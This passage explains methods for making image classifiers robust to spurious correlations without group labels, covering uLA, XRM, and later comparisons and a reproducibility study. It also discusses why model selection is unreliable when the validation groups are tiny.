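*Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) introduces bias-unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA). In place of bias labels, uLA uses the predictions of a classifier built on a network pretrained by self-supervised learning. The label this classifier predicts for an image serves as the image's estimated bias attribute. During training, uLA corrects the main model's outputs for the relation between the class labels and these predictions. Because the classifier stays fixed, its predictions can also divide the validation set into groups, which uLA uses to choose its settings and decide when to stop training.

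Suppose a validation set contains 990 aligned digits and 10 conflicting ones, and the fixed classifier follows colour exactly. Sorting the images by their label and the classifier's prediction gives the same four groups as true colour labels would. On the two small groups, the colour rule scores 0% and the shape rule about 97%, so the shape rule comes out ahead even though nobody has labelled the colours.

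Now suppose that the classifier has learned something about shape. It gets five of the conflicting images right but 20 badly written aligned images wrong. The colour rule classifies 20 of its 25 errors correctly. If the shape rule fails on those 20 and gets only the other five right, it scores 20% on the errors and the colour rule scores 80%, so tuning selects the colour rule. Premises 3 and 4 therefore have to hold on the validation data too.

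The other method, cross-risk minimisation, comes from *Discovering environments with XRM* (2023). It has these steps:

1. Assign each training example at random to one of two networks.
2. Train each network on its own examples, and let it predict the labels of the other network's examples.
3. Replace an example's label with the prediction of the network that did not train on it, with a probability that grows with that network's confidence.
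4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until training converges.
5. Put every example that at least one of the networks gets wrong in one environment, and all the others in a second. Do the same for the validation examples.

If the most likely class has probability $p$ and there are $n$ classes, the probability of replacing the label is

$$\left(p - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{n}{n-1}$$

With two classes, this is 0 for an undecided network ($p = 0.5$) and 0.9 for a confident one ($p = 0.95$). If the second network has learned the colour rule, it will confidently call a green 0 a 1. The first network will then usually see that image labelled 1, which fits the colour rule. Replacing labels therefore removes counterexamples from the training data and strengthens the bias in both networks. A network can still memorise a counterexample in its own half, but the other network cannot, so the other network's error still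 identifies the counterexample.

XRM trains to convergence, so it doesn't require choosing a stopping point, which made JTT hard to tune. A debiasing method can then treat the two environments within each class as groups for both training and tuning.

The argument about the two worlds applies to both methods. XRM computes its environments from inputs and labels alone, and uLA's self-supervised pretraining adds only information about the inputs. Each method would therefore select the same classifier whether the target was shape or colour. In place of bias labels, uLA uses the assumption that a classifier built on self-supervised features relies on the unwanted cue, and XRM uses the same assumption about two networks that reinforce each other's predictions.

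### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers are more explicit about the labels that tuning requires. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) classes JTT and EIIL as methods that use validation group labels, alongside deep feature reweighting, which refits the last layer. *SAGE* (2026) lists JTT twice for CelebA, once with validation labels and once without. It also lists DISC, which uses no group labels, at 88.7% on Waterbirds and 73.5% on MetaShift. Deep feature reweighting, which uses validation labels, reached 92.9% and 72.8%. Methods can therefore perform well on these benchmarks without group labels, though the theorem implies that they too depend on some assumption about the bias.

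Other comparisons still use group labels to choose the final model for every method. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the best saved version of each model by worst-group accuracy, even for methods designed to work without group labels. The aim was to treat all the methods alike, which makes the ranking fairer, but it probably overstates how well a label-free method would do when no labels are available.

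In an April 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested five ways of correcting a biased image classifier when labelled counterexamples are scarce. They did not test JTT or LfF, but methods that use an auxiliary model face the same tuning problem. Most of their datasets had 800 training and 200 validation images, and the smallest groups had only eight images in training and two in validation.

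A group with two validation images can only have an accuracy of 0%, 50% or 100%. In the versions with two small groups, a classifier that gets counterexamples right half the time has a one in 16 chance of getting all four validation counterexamples right. If someone tries 20 such classifiers and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets all four right is about 72%, so an extensive search can end up selecting a model that was just lucky.

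The results were erratic. On smiling faces with a misleading watermark, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true bias labels and 40.8% with labels estimated by a clustering tool, even though only 20% of the estimated labels were correct in one of the small groups. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mainly to the tiny validation groups. On the same faces, a method that penalises sensitivity to the bias averaged 68.7% accuracy over the groups with true labels and 57.0% with estimated ones. Another of its 20 highest-ranked models trained with estimated labels would have almost matched the result with true labels, so the estimated labels were good enough to train an effective correction but not to select it.

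The clustering tool also found biases that nobody had asked about. In a dataset where gender was the bias for hair colour, it often grouped the faces by background colour instead. Background colour may have been a real shortcut in this small sample, but there were no labels to check this.

*ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports a similar problem in multi-group learning, where a model has to do well on many groups at once. With little data, tuning by worst-group loss was unreliable and could result in a higher worst-group loss than tuning by overall loss. The paper recommends overall loss in such cases. This advice is risky when there is a strong bias, because overall loss favours the colour rule, but worst-group loss is noisy when there are very few labelled counterexamples.

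The most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needs no bias labels. It makes small changes to an image until the classifier's prediction changes, then asks a teacher whether the image's true class has changed too. If not, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label. It had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. On the watermarked faces, it raised average group accuracy from 51.3% to 79.6% and worst-group accuracy from 7.3% to 51.2%.

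The teacher only has to know the target, which a domain expert may well know even when nobody has noticed the bias. But the expert would have to judge several altered versions of every image. In the experiments, a network trained on data without the correlation judged them instead. In practice, having such data would make debiasing unnecessary.
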